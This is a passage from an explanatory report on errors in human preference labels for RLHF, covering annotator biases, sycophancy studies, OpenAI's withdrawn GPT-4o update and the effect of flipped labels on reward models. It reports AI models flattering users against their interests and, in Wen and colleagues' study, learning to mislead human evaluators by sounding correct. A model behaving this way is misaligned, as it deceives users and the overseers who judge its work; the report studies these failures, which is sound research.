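Abercrombie and colleagues treat a text as straightforward when people agree both with one another and with their own earlier labels, but a bias that everyone shares would produce the same pattern. In *TaP*, AI judges agreed with one another more than 90% of the time, well above the rate among humans, though they may share biases as well as standards.

Systematic error can make people look more reliable. In the earlier example, one response is longer but worse by one unit of reward, and β is 1. An annotator who ignores length picks the longer response 27% of the time and gives the same answer again 61% of the time. If length sways the annotator as much as four units of reward would, those figures rise to 95% and 91%.

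Swapping the order of the responses the second time can expose an annotator who always picks the one on the left, but not one who favours length or a confident tone. To detect those biases, researchers have to vary length or tone while keeping quality the same, or check the annotator's choice against a known answer.

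## Which errors do annotators share?

If five annotators each pick the better of two responses 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right 94% of the time. If each is still right 80% of the time but all make their mistakes on the same pairs, because those pairs contain a fault that none of them notices, the majority will be right only 80% of the time, even with five hundred annotators. Most real groups probably make both kinds of mistake. If a shared error makes everyone wrong on a tenth of the pairs and independent mistakes account for the rest of each annotator's 20% error rate, a majority of five will be right 89% of the time, and adding annotators cannot raise that above 90%.

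Averaging works well when errors are mostly independent. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), practising attorneys compared AI-written legal documents produced at three intended levels of quality. Single judgments matched the intended order only 67% of the time, but rankings that pooled about 50 judgments per task correlated with it at 0.91 on average. Yang and colleagues also warn that annotators can agree because they all respond to the same surface features, which may have little to do with quality.

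### Length

Length is the most familiar of these features. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found that chosen responses were slightly longer on average than rejected ones, a bias it describes as consistent but modest. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that preferred answers to clinical cases were systematically longer, and that more strongly preferred answers tended to score worse on safety-critical qualities such as accuracy.

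Majority voting can exaggerate even a slight shared bias. Suppose two responses are equally good and each annotator independently picks the longer one 55% of the time. A majority vote among five annotators will favour the longer response 59% of the time, and a vote among a thousand will do so more than 99% of the time. If the developer trains on every label instead of the majority vote, the longer response's reward will be only 0.2 higher (with β = 1).

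These findings are correlations, though, and a longer response may win because it answers more of the question. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) concedes that people often favour detailed responses and sometimes ask for them, so length should perhaps have some influence. Zhang and colleagues' study of disagreement suggests that annotators also differ in how much detail they want. These differences partly cancel out across annotators, leaving only the average preference.

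### Confident tone

Annotators notice a confident tone immediately, but checking a fact takes work. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested whether tone affects how many errors people notice. The models used are now several generations old, but the experiment was testing the annotators. The researchers told the models to write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides either assertively or with caution and uncertainty, and hid these instructions from the annotators. One group of crowd workers rated the quality of the outputs, another marked errors, and a third rated assertiveness. The experiment covered 1,500 outputs, including some with simpler or more complex language. The researchers also checked 300 examples themselves for each type of error.

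The crowd workers marked fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and the gap was larger for assertive outputs. The crowd workers marked more factual errors in cautious outputs than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer in the cautious ones. The cautious outputs tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong.

Ratings of assertiveness correlated with ratings of overall quality at 0.68. Hosking and colleagues point out that people may like assertive writing, or good writing may seem assertive. The missed errors are stronger evidence of a mistake, because the annotators who missed them were asked about facts, not about what they liked. The main weakness is that the researchers used their own checks as the standard, which they acknowledge were not strictly unbiased.

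People may give factual errors little weight in their overall preferences, even when they notice them. In a related test with 900 outputs, a refusal to answer lowered the quality rating much more than a factual error did.

### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them when it should not. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for its origins in HH-RLHF, the Anthropic dataset that Wu later used to study choice blindness. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of responses on 23 features, such as which response was more truthful or better matched the user's beliefs, and then used the features to predict which response the annotator had chosen. The predictions were right for 71% of held-out pairs, about as accurate as a large reward model trained on the same data. No single feature changed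 the chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, but matching the user's views was consistently among the most predictive. Truthfulness also made a response more likely to be chosen.

Agreement is often the right response, so a preference for it is not necessarily a bias. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) therefore separates responses to valid user claims from responses to invalid ones. An AI grader scored how far each response agreed with the user, in three datasets with different kinds of judges.

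| Dataset | Who judged | More agreeable response won | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable response won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowd workers, choosing as if they had written the request | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors to a public website, judging answers to their own prompts | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries, for a study of diverse values | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

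People chose the more agreeable of two responses 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and about 52% in Community Alignment. This preference was often strongest when agreement was appropriate, as with valid factual claims. But when users made invalid claims about morality or relationships, people in Chatbot Arena still chose the more agreeable response more often, by 23 percentage points. The margin was 3 points in HH-RLHF, and in Community Alignment people chose the less agreeable response slightly more often.

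The variation suggests that people's preference for agreement isn't fixed. Bhattacharjee and colleagues think it depends on who is judging, what examples they see and what the instructions ask. The comparison can't show which of these matters most, because the datasets differ in all three.

### How people rate flattering models

Experiments provide more direct evidence, because researchers can control how much a model flatters. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people. In one, 800 people each discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI model that either affirmed what they had done or did not. Those who got the affirming model became more convinced that they were in the right, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and less willing to apologise or repair the relationship,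 but they rated its responses as better. An earlier version of the paper (2025) reports a 9% difference in rated quality. According to an article from United Nations University, participants rated the two models as equally objective.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared four versions of one model that differed only in their instructions. Two hundred people discussed policy questions, such as whether to ban single-use plastics, with one version each. On average, people rated their satisfaction with the version that put accuracy first at 3.76 out of 5, and with the default version, which had no special instructions, at 4.41. They also rated the accuracy-first version lower for respect and trust. On a separate benchmark that pressed each version to accept wrong answers, the accuracy-first version finished with 82% of its answers correct, the default version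 with 60%, and the most flattering version with 9%.

The policy questions had no correct answer, so this result doesn't show that people prefer wrong answers. The instructions changed both the model's manner and how readily it agreed, so people may have disliked the way it disagreed. In an experiment with imagined conflicts, Cheng and colleagues varied warmth separately from agreement and found that the effects of agreement did not depend on a warm style.

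People like flattery only up to a point. In Naveed and Fain's experiment, the two versions told to flatter got no better ratings than the ordinary model, which already agreed with users much of the time. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) had people judge replies to personal and work conflicts. Ratings improved as replies went from critical to neutral or mildly affirming, then fell once the replies became openly flattering. People seem to want support but give a reply lower ratings when they can see it is meant to please them.

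### The GPT-4o withdrawal

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered users too much. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April, changed the model's instructions late on Sunday to limit the damage, and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

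The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One was an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It thought the user ratings had probably contributed, since users sometimes favour more agreeable responses.

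User preferences also influenced OpenAI's decision to release the model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, and OpenAI sided with the users. None of its pre-release checks tested for sycophancy. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and not enough on how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

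OpenAI changed several things at once and hasn't published an experiment that isolates the effect of the ratings, so nobody outside the company can tell how much they contributed. The test before release is clearer evidence that users lean the same way. Asking more users the same question would probably have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong decision.

### Faults that annotators cannot see

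Annotators can also share an error because none of them knows enough to spot it. Sharma and colleagues collected 266 common misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user stated one. Five crowd workers compared a reply that agreed with the user and one that corrected them, and could not look anything up. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise as false. The workers did not necessarily hold the misconception themselves, so a wish to hear their own views confirmed can't fully explain their mistakes. The false replies were unusually persuasive, because the researchers had used a reward model to pick each one from 4,096 attempts.

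Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured such errors before and after a model went through RLHF. They gave 35 experienced readers three minutes to decide whether a model had answered a question about a long passage correctly. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run it on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts. The researchers trained two versions of the model for the reading task, one with a reward model built for that task and the other with a reward model built from Chatbot Arena preferences.

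| Task | Wrong verdicts before RLHF | After | Incorrect outputs approved before RLHF | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, task-specific reward model | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passages, general reward model | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll raise serious criticisms of these increases. They examined the code and found that it had cut the passages so short during training that at least 86% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question, and that the reward model did not see the passages. The language model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and could raise its reward mainly by sounding correct. When the three researchers fixed these problems for the general reward model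 and switched to a newer language model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They did not repeat the human evaluation.

The criticism is mostly about how much RLHF increases people's errors. It applies less to the error rates before RLHF, which were already high. The readers were wrong more than 40% of the time even with the passage in front of them, while guessing between the two possible verdicts would be wrong half the time.

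Wen and colleagues' programming data also suggest that evaluators made many of the same mistakes. Their verdicts correlated at 0.49 with whether the program worked, but at 0.63 with one another's. If their mistakes had been independent, the correlation between evaluators should have been only about 0.24 (0.49 × 0.49). A likely reason for the shared mistakes is that evaluators checked programs in similar ways. In a pilot study, they wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so a program that failed only on unusual inputs could pass every evaluator's tests.

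### Tired or distressed annotators

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that annotators' working conditions could produce another shared error. Some annotators may move between comparing responses and labelling disturbing material, often for the same contractors and under similar pressure. If sustained stress changes what they reward, their labels will reflect the change. Suppose annotators are indifferent between a plain reply and an emotionally supportive one when rested, but pick the supportive one 70% of the time when under strain. If half the labels come from people under strain, the supportive reply wins 60% of the time, however many labels the developer collects.

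Nobody has yet tested whether stress shifts preferences in this way. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present this as a hypothesis with a plan for testing it, and acknowledge that most public evidence of strain comes from content moderation and safety labelling, not preference comparisons. Available datasets usually don't record the information a test would need, such as how long an annotator had been working or what they had seen beforehand.

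### When a shared leaning is an error

Whether a shared tendency counts as an error depends on what the developer wants the label to record. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes a French government website where people compare AI models, notes that the effects of style are hard to separate from genuine preference. It attributes many of them to general tendencies of human judgment rather than annotation errors. That is reasonable if the aim is to record what people like, but less reasonable if a developer then treats the winning response as the more accurate one.

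An annotator's preference is easiest to call an error when it rests on a false belief. Someone who picks a longer answer because she enjoys the detail has made no mistake, but someone who picks it because she believes an extra paragraph that the model fabricated would presumably change her answer if she found out. The annotators in Hosking et al. and the evaluators in Wen et al. made this kind of error, because they were trying to judge facts and got them wrong.

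A preference for flattery is harder to classify as an error. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports an experiment in which 500 people talked briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, then chose one to continue with. More than half (54.6%) chose the sycophantic one. They were more likely than the other participants to say that their choice understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. Many of them apparently chose it because they wanted to feel understood.

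It is harder to say that the people in Cheng and colleagues' experiments knew what they were choosing if they thought the affirming model was as objective as the other one. Someone who values a reply as an impartial opinion might value it much less after learning that the model would also have sided with the other person in the quarrel. Researchers could test this by telling people about the model's behavior and asking them to rate the reply again. Lower ratings would be good evidence that part of the original preference was an error. People who still liked the reply just as much would be expressing a taste, and a developer who overrode it would need a reason other than error, such as the harm to the other person.

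## Is behaviour a more reliable guide than asking?

Behaviour isn't a more reliable guide than asking in general, and it often measures something different. It is good evidence of what people will do again but much weaker evidence of what they would want on reflection. A developer might still prefer to use behaviour because people share some errors when they judge AI responses. AI companies can observe a lot of it, such as how long people stay in a conversation and whether they come back. Many economists also trust revealed preferences, which they infer from behaviour, more than survey answers, because people lose little by giving an inaccurate answer.

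### Measuring willingness to take risks

Researchers have compared self-reports with behaviour most thoroughly for risk preference, or how willing someone is to take risks. They can ask people to describe their attitude to risk or to say how often they smoke, drink or gamble. They can also give people a task, such as choosing between lotteries or inflating a simulated balloon that may burst. *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) combined data on 358 such measures from 579,114 respondents.

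| Kind of measure | Estimated reliability | 95% interval | Average correlation with others of the same kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-described attitude | 0.61 | 0.52–0.70 | 0.41 |
| Self-reported frequency of risky activities | 0.60 | 0.42–0.78 | 0.21 |
| Behavioural task | 0.25 | 0.17–0.34 | 0.20 |

These figures concern how well a measure ranks people, not how accurate any single choice is. Reliability here is the share of the variation between people's scores that isn't random error:

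$$\text{reliability} = \frac{\text{variance of real differences between people}}{\text{variance of real differences} + \text{variance of random error}}$$

If random error in each person's score on a task has a standard deviation of 5 points and people's true scores have a standard deviation of 10, reliability is 100/125, or 0.80. If people are more alike and their true scores have a standard deviation of 3, reliability is 9/34, or 0.26, although the task measures each person just as precisely. A reliability of 0.25 therefore doesn't mean that three quarters of people's choices were mistakes. A reliability of 0.61 doesn't mean that people describe themselves correctly 61% of the time either, since someone who always claims to be bolder than he is would be perfectly consistent. The repeat agreement of 70% to 80% in choice surveys is a different quantity because it concerns single choices.

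Bagaïni and colleagues suggest several reasons tasks do worse. A tightly structured task may override people's usual tendencies, and their choices may partly reflect how good they are with numbers. Researchers also need many trials to estimate a tendency, whereas someone answering a question can draw on years of memories.

The average correlations between the three kinds of measure are only about 0.1 or less. Random error explains only part of this. Self-descriptions have a reliability of 0.61 and tasks 0.25, so if both measured the same thing, they should correlate at about 0.39 (the square root of 0.61 × 0.25). Self-descriptions and tasks probably measure partly different things, so a developer could not treat the task as the true preference and the self-description as a distorted report of it.

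Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017), in *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, found much the same when they gave 39 measures to the same 1,507 adults. Self-descriptions correlated with tasks at only 0.06 on average, and the tasks correlated with one another at only 0.08. Self-descriptions also correlated more strongly than tasks with the risky activities people reported in daily life, at an average of 0.13 compared with 0.03. Both correlations are weak, and the first may be higher partly because people's habits of answering questions affect both their self-descriptions and their reports of risky activities.

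A lottery task is not much like using an AI assistant every day, and some everyday behaviour is very stable. Bagaïni and colleagues estimated a reliability of 0.91 for reports of smoking, the highest of any domain. But a steady smoker may wish not to want cigarettes, like the one in Hirschman's example.

### Predicting real decisions from surveys

In surveys, health researchers ask people to choose between hypothetical options. They fit a statistical model to the answers and use it to predict whether each person will accept a real treatment or service. This resembles fitting a reward model, except that the researchers can sometimes check the predictions against what people later do.

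*Consistency between stated and revealed preferences* (Lambooij, Harmsen and colleagues, 2015) compared the two among parents in the Netherlands who were deciding whether to vaccinate a newborn against hepatitis B. *How well do discrete choice experiments predict health choices?* (Quaife, Terris-Prestholt and colleagues, 2018) pooled that study with five others. The table lists four of the six studies, and its last row covers all six.

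| Decision | Predicted to accept | Accepted | Correct predictions | Correct if predicting "yes" for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccinating a newborn | 224 of 247 | 208 | 80% | 84% |
| Treatment for latent tuberculosis | 177 of 204 | 153 | 82% | 75% |
| Chlamydia screening | 90 of 111 | 107 | 81% | 96% |
| Health check at a pharmacy | 88 of 128 | 34 | 52% | 27% |
| All six studies | 700 of 844 | 638 | 75% | 76% |

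Overall, the surveys were right no more often than someone who predicted that everyone would accept. They did contain some information, though, because about half of the people they predicted would decline did so, compared with a fifth of those they predicted would accept. Part of that difference comes from the pharmacy study, in which most people declined, but a difference remains when that study is left out.

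After allowing for differences between the studies, Quaife and colleagues estimated that the surveys correctly predicted 88% of acceptances (sensitivity) and 34% of refusals (specificity). A later review by Zhang, Anh Ho and colleagues (2025), *Prediction accuracy of discrete choice experiments in health-related research*, pooled ten studies and found a similar sensitivity of 89% but a higher specificity of 52%. The 95% interval for this second specificity estimate runs from 32% to 72%, and accuracy varied greatly between studies, so it is hard to say how accurate a new survey would be.

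These estimates may be too favourable. Quaife and colleagues point out that most of the studies had no record of what some respondents later did. For example, the vaccination study had 906 survey responses but compared predictions with behaviour for only 247 people. If people who accepted were easier to follow up, the surveys would look more accurate than they are.

Surveys seem to predict acceptance better than refusal. Ordinary preference labels contain even less information about refusal, because an annotator who has to pick the better of two responses usually can't record that they would use neither.

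### Saying more than one would pay

People also tend to say they would pay more for something than they actually pay, a gap economists call hypothetical bias. *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods* (Schmidt and Bijmolt, 2020) combined 115 comparisons from 77 studies and found that people overstated what they would pay by 21% on average. They understated it in 16 of the comparisons.

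The size of the bias depends on what researchers ask about and which studies they include. *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias* reports that people overstated by a factor of two, based on 462 observations from 87 economic valuation studies. Some researchers try to reduce the bias by warning people about it before they answer. Xhakollari, Asioli and Nayga (2025), in *Mitigating hypothetical bias in choice Experiments*, examined 12 studies of such warnings and found contrasting results. Three studies found that the warnings worked, and four had mixed results.

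Schmidt and Bijmolt found that the ratio of stated to real willingness to pay was about 11% higher when researchers inferred the stated amount from choices or other indirect judgments than when they asked people to name a price. Marketing researchers have often assumed that people answer more realistically when they choose between products. Comparisons may therefore be more consistent than prices, as in the gambling experiments, but no closer to what people would do with their own money.

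If people overstated the value of everything by 21%, their ranking of the options would stay the same. But the exaggeration was about 18% greater for specialty goods, which people take particular trouble to find, than for everyday ones. Suppose a specialty good is really worth 10% less to someone than an everyday one. With the extra exaggeration, they would report valuing it about 6% more, reversing the order.

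Annotators could make a similar mistake because they don't have to live with the results of their choices. An annotator can easily prefer a long, ambitious plan when someone else will have to carry it out. But these studies covered consumer goods and public programmes rather than AI responses, so they don't show how large such an effect would be for annotators.

### When people use what they say they don't want

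So far, real decisions have been the standard for judging what people say. This standard makes sense for predicting vaccinations or sales, but less so when people regret what they do.

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested this on Twitter (now X) in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. Twitter ranked tweets by predicting whether a person would reply to them, share them, linger on them or engage in other ways. For each of 806 users, the researchers collected the first ten tweets in this ranking and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. They mixed the two sets and asked the user about each tweet, including whether they wanted to see others like it.

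Twitter's own experiments had found that the ranking made people spend more time on the site. Yet people liked its selection only slightly more than the most recent tweets (0.06 standard deviations), and they liked the political tweets it selected less than the most recent political tweets (0.18 standard deviations). The political tweets it selected also expressed much more anger (0.75 standard deviations), and the ranking as a whole showed readers more hostility towards their political opponents. For political tweets, judging the ranking by time spent would therefore have led Twitter to a different conclusion than asking its users.

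But the answers were biased too. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked each person's roughly 20 tweets by how much the person said they wanted them, the top ten were less angry and less partisan, mostly because they included fewer tweets from the other side and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. With only about 20 tweets per person, the researchers couldn't test whether people would have welcomed more civil tweets from their opponents. These answers are better evidence than clicks of what people endorse, but they aren't conclusive, partly because rating 20 tweets in a row leaves little opportunity for reflection.

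### Why longer use can mean more value or less

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, use a mathematical model to show why a company can't tell whether people like what it gives them by collecting more data on how long they stay. They compare the company to a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of crisps and refills it. The guest may have loved the crisps, or may be hoping that someone will take the bowl away.

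In their model, a user looks at one item after another. An impulsive self sometimes moves straight on to the next item, and otherwise a reflective self decides whether to stay. Each item is worth v on average to the reflective self while it is still interested, and it remains interested after each item with probability q. The time spent on an item would have been worth W elsewhere. The impulsive self takes over after any given item with probability p, which the researchers call moreishness. If the user visits at all, the expected number of items and the expected net value to the reflective self are

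$$\text{items} = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p} \qquad\qquad \text{value} = \frac{v-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

The first term in each formula covers the time the user wants to spend, and the second covers the time after the reflective self has lost interest, when each further item adds to the count and subtracts W from the value. If the expected value is negative, the reflective self stays away altogether. In the table, W is 1.

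| Content | v | q | p | Items viewed | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2 | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Interesting for longer | 2 | 0.95 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Needs more items, each less useful | 1.4 | 0.95 | 0 | 20 | 8 |
| More moreish | 2 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 14 | 6 |
| As moreish as the user will tolerate | 2 | 0.9 | 10/11 | 20 | 0 |
| More moreish still | 2 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0 | 0 |

Three of these changes double the number of items viewed, but the value to the user doubles in one case, falls slightly in another and disappears in the third. A company that measured only the length of visits could not tell them apart. If it kept making its content more moreish, visits would grow steadily longer until the user suddenly left for good.

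The third row may be the most relevant to AI assistants because it involves no loss of self-control. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough. Similarly, someone may send an assistant ten messages because the conversation is useful or because the first nine replies didn't solve the problem.

The model shows that longer use can mean less value, but not how often this happens. It also assumes that the reflective self's preferences are the real ones. Someone who thinks an evening of silly videos was well spent might reject that assumption.

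The researchers suggest three ways a company can get the missing information. It can ask people how long they meant to stay and compare the answer with how long they stayed. It can check whether visits are getting longer while fewer people visit, which would suggest that the content is moreish and of little value. It can also suggest a break. People who are still interested will mostly carry on, while those continuing on impulse have a chance to leave.

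### Clicks, return visits and thumbs-up ratings

A click shows that something caught a person's attention, usually before they could judge whether it was worth it. The number of clicks also depends on how much a person sees. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) studied what rarely active users of a recommendation service did before they became regular users. Several shallow signals reversed direction after correction for the number of items shown, while saving an item remained a positive sign. A developer who trains on clicks should therefore at least correct for exposure and not treat clicks as evidence that a response was accurate or useful.

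Return visits seem more promising, because people have usually had time to think before they come back. In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, the reflective self alone decides whether to visit. But it returns whenever it expects any gain, so someone who gains 1 from each visit comes back as reliably as someone who gains 10. *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems* (2024) cites earlier findings that real people also return out of habit, compulsion or a lack of alternatives. Return visits are also harder to use for training because they are infrequent, happen long after the response and are only partly due to it. They are better suited to comparing whole versions of an assistant than to labelling individual replies.

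A thumbs-up is a statement of approval, so it is not really revealed preference. Unlike most annotators, users rate answers to their own questions and may be affected by the results. But they often rate an answer before they know those results, and people who leave ratings may differ from those who don't. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) found that, at least in the short term, users gave favourable ratings to conversations with Anthropic's Claude that risked distorting their beliefs, values or actions. The paper warns that training on such ratings could create bad incentives. OpenAI suspected a similar problem when it withdrew its GPT-4o update. Thumbs-up ratings are reasonable evidence of whether people liked a reply when they read it. To find out whether the advice helped, a developer would have to ask again after the user had tried it.

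## What does label error do to a reward model and the model trained on it?

Random label errors mostly shrink the difference between a reward model's scores for better and worse responses, while errors that consistently favor one kind of response train it to score the wrong responses higher. Training a language model on the reward can then make this bias much larger.

### Random flips shrink the reward gap

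Suppose a person prefers response A to response B with the probability that the Bradley–Terry model gives, σ(Δ). Here Δ is the true reward gap, β is 1, and σ is the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^−Δ). Something, perhaps a misclick, then reverses the recorded label with probability ε, the flip rate, whatever the pair. The label favours A if the person preferred A and nothing flipped it, or if the person preferred B and something did:

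$$P = (1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma(\Delta) + \varepsilon\,(1-\sigma(\Delta)) = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)\,\sigma(\Delta)$$

If response A's true reward is 2 higher than B's, A would get 88% of the labels without flips. With a 20% flip rate, it gets 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.88, or 73%. Standard reward model training doesn't correct for flips, so the model fits the gap that would produce 73%, which is ln(0.73/0.27), or about 1. This is half the true gap, but A still scores higher than B.

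| True gap | Fitted gap, 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 1.42 | 0.99 | 0.31 |
| 5 | 2.14 | 1.36 | 0.40 |

The better of two responses still gets the higher fitted reward at any flip rate below 50%. Large reward gaps shrink most, because no response can get more than 1 − ε of the labels, where ε is the flip rate. At a 20% flip rate the fitted gap cannot exceed 1.39, so a disastrous response scores only a little lower than a poor one.

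Flips also increase the number of labels a developer needs to find the order. On close pairs, the developer needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels to be as sure which response is better as it would be without flips. That is 2.8 times as many at a flip rate of 20% and 25 times as many at 40%.

In the repeat studies, people departed from their usual judgment of AI responses 20% to 32% of the time. These rates do not give a value for ε because they include the inconsistency on close pairs that the Bradley–Terry model already allows for.

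Whether the shrinkage matters depends on how the developer uses the reward. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) argues that a reward model only needs to rank responses correctly, since the highest-scoring response is the same however large the gaps are. But *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that reinforcement learning is slow when a language model's responses all get similar rewards, even if the reward model ranks them accurately. A developer can widen the gaps by multiplying every reward by a constant, but the large gaps will still be too small relative to the small ones.

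### A leaning can reverse the order

Now let length sway the annotators. If A is longer than B by ℓ hundred words, and each hundred words sways people as much as w units of reward would, then

$$P = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)\,\sigma(\Delta + w\ell)$$

LMSYS (2024), the organisation behind Chatbot Arena, added such terms to its Bradley–Terry model, for length and the number of headings and lists.

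Suppose A is better by 2 but 300 words shorter, and w is 1. The annotators respond to a gap of 2 − 3 = −1, so they prefer A only 27% of the time. If 20% of the labels are then flipped, 36% of them favor A, and the fitted gap is −0.57 instead of the true 2. As in the earlier example of length, collecting more labels only makes the developer more confident in the wrong order.

The order reverses only where annotators' bias toward longer responses outweighs the difference in quality. If A were 100 words shorter, it would still win. The argument that order is enough assumes that annotators pick the better response at least half the time at every reward gap, and this bias breaks that assumption on some pairs.

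If strain usually shifts annotators' judgments in one direction, as Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest it might, the labels will be biased in that direction even when each annotator's state is independent of everyone else's.

### Reward models trained on swapped labels

Wu, who ran the choice blindness experiment with annotators, also tested how wrong labels affect reward models. Wu swapped the chosen and rejected responses at random in 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the 160,800 training pairs in HH-RLHF, then trained two reward models on each version: DeBERTa-v3-base, with 86 million parameters, and Gemma-2-2B, with 2 billion. Both were tested on 8,552 other pairs with their original labels.

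The reward margin is the average amount by which a model scores the chosen response above the rejected one. According to curves that Wu fitted to the results, it halved when 16% of labels were swapped for the smaller model and 33% for the larger. Accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the chosen response scored higher, changed much less at low rates. These are the smaller model's results:

| Labels swapped | Fall in accuracy | Test pairs ordered differently from the clean model |
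|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 points | 11% |
| 30% | 4.5 points | 20% |
| 50% | 17.4 points | 44% |

By the flip-rate formula, randomly swapping 25% of the labels should halve a gap. The larger model's figure is higher, but Wu tested no rate between 30% and 50%, so the estimate depends heavily on the shape of the curve.

Accuracy is insensitive partly because a gap can shrink a lot without changing sign. Errors in the test labels also make the damage look smaller, since a model that gets a pair wrong will sometimes match a wrong label. Wu estimates that 10% to 15% of the dataset's original labels were wrong. If 15% of the test labels are wrong, a measured fall of 4.5 points is a real fall of about 6.4. The true error rate may be higher. If researchers and crowd workers made independent errors at the same rate, their 63% agreement on the dataset would imply that about a quarter of the labels are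 wrong.

As the formula predicts, the models became unsure rather than confidently wrong. The smaller model's confident correct predictions fell from 39% of test pairs to almost none when 50% of the labels were swapped, and its confident wrong predictions did not increase. But the correlation between its scores and response length rose from 0.16 on clean labels to 0.29 with 30% swapped. Longer responses still tended to rank higher at 50%, where the labels contained no information about quality or length, so that tendency must have come from the model or the training process.

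### Picking the best of 64

A developer can use a reward model without further training by generating several responses and keeping the one that scores highest. Wu tested this with 200 prompts and 64 responses to each. Reward models trained on corrupted labels picked the best of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 64 responses, and the reward model trained on clean labels scored the picks. When the selecting model was also trained on clean labels, selection raised that score by 0.335. When half of its training labels were swapped, selection did no better than picking at random.

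Every reward model scored its picks higher as the number of candidates grew, even with half the labels swapped. This is because adding candidates can raise the highest score but never lower it, whatever the scores measure. A developer who tracks only this score will therefore see what looks like steady progress whether or not the labels are accurate.

The main weakness of this test is the judge, which learned from the original labels and would share any bias in them. The clean model was also, in effect, judging its own picks. Wu did not train a language model on the corrupted rewards.

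### Swapping the close calls

In another test, Wu swapped all the labels in the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins, and separately in the 30% with the largest. Swapping the small-margin labels nearly destroyed the reward signal in both models. It changed how the smaller model ordered 40% of test pairs, compared with 23% after swapping the large-margin labels. Wu concludes that errors do the most harm on close pairs, where people are least sure.

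But people who can't tell two responses apart will guess, and about half their guesses will match the original label. If annotators guessed on the least clear 30% of pairs, only about 15% of all labels would change, and the labels on those pairs would be uninformative. Wu instead flipped every label on those pairs, which replaces a weak preference with its opposite. Suppose people pick A 60% of the time, which a reward model would fit as a reward gap of 0.4. Guessing would lower A's share to 50% and the gap to 0, while flipping every label would lower them to 40% and −0.4. Because this flips every label on close pairs and none on the rest, a reward model can learn the pattern from whatever the close pairs have in common.

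Wu's result is still puzzling, because swapping all of the clearest pairs also reversed labels systematically but did much less damage. Wu suggests that close pairs contribute most to what a reward model learns. That makes sense for correct labels, which barely change the scores when the pair is obvious, but reversed labels on obvious pairs should change the scores a lot.

### How optimisation enlarges a leaning

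A language model trained on a reward can lean much further than the annotators did. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove when this happens. Let g be 1 for a response that agrees with a user's false belief and 0 for one that corrects it. Perfect training on a reward r, with a penalty for drifting from the starting model, multiplies the probability of each response by e^(ηr) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Here η is one divided by the weight of the penalty, so a higher η means stronger optimisation. (The paper writes β for this.) The share of agreeing responses then changes by

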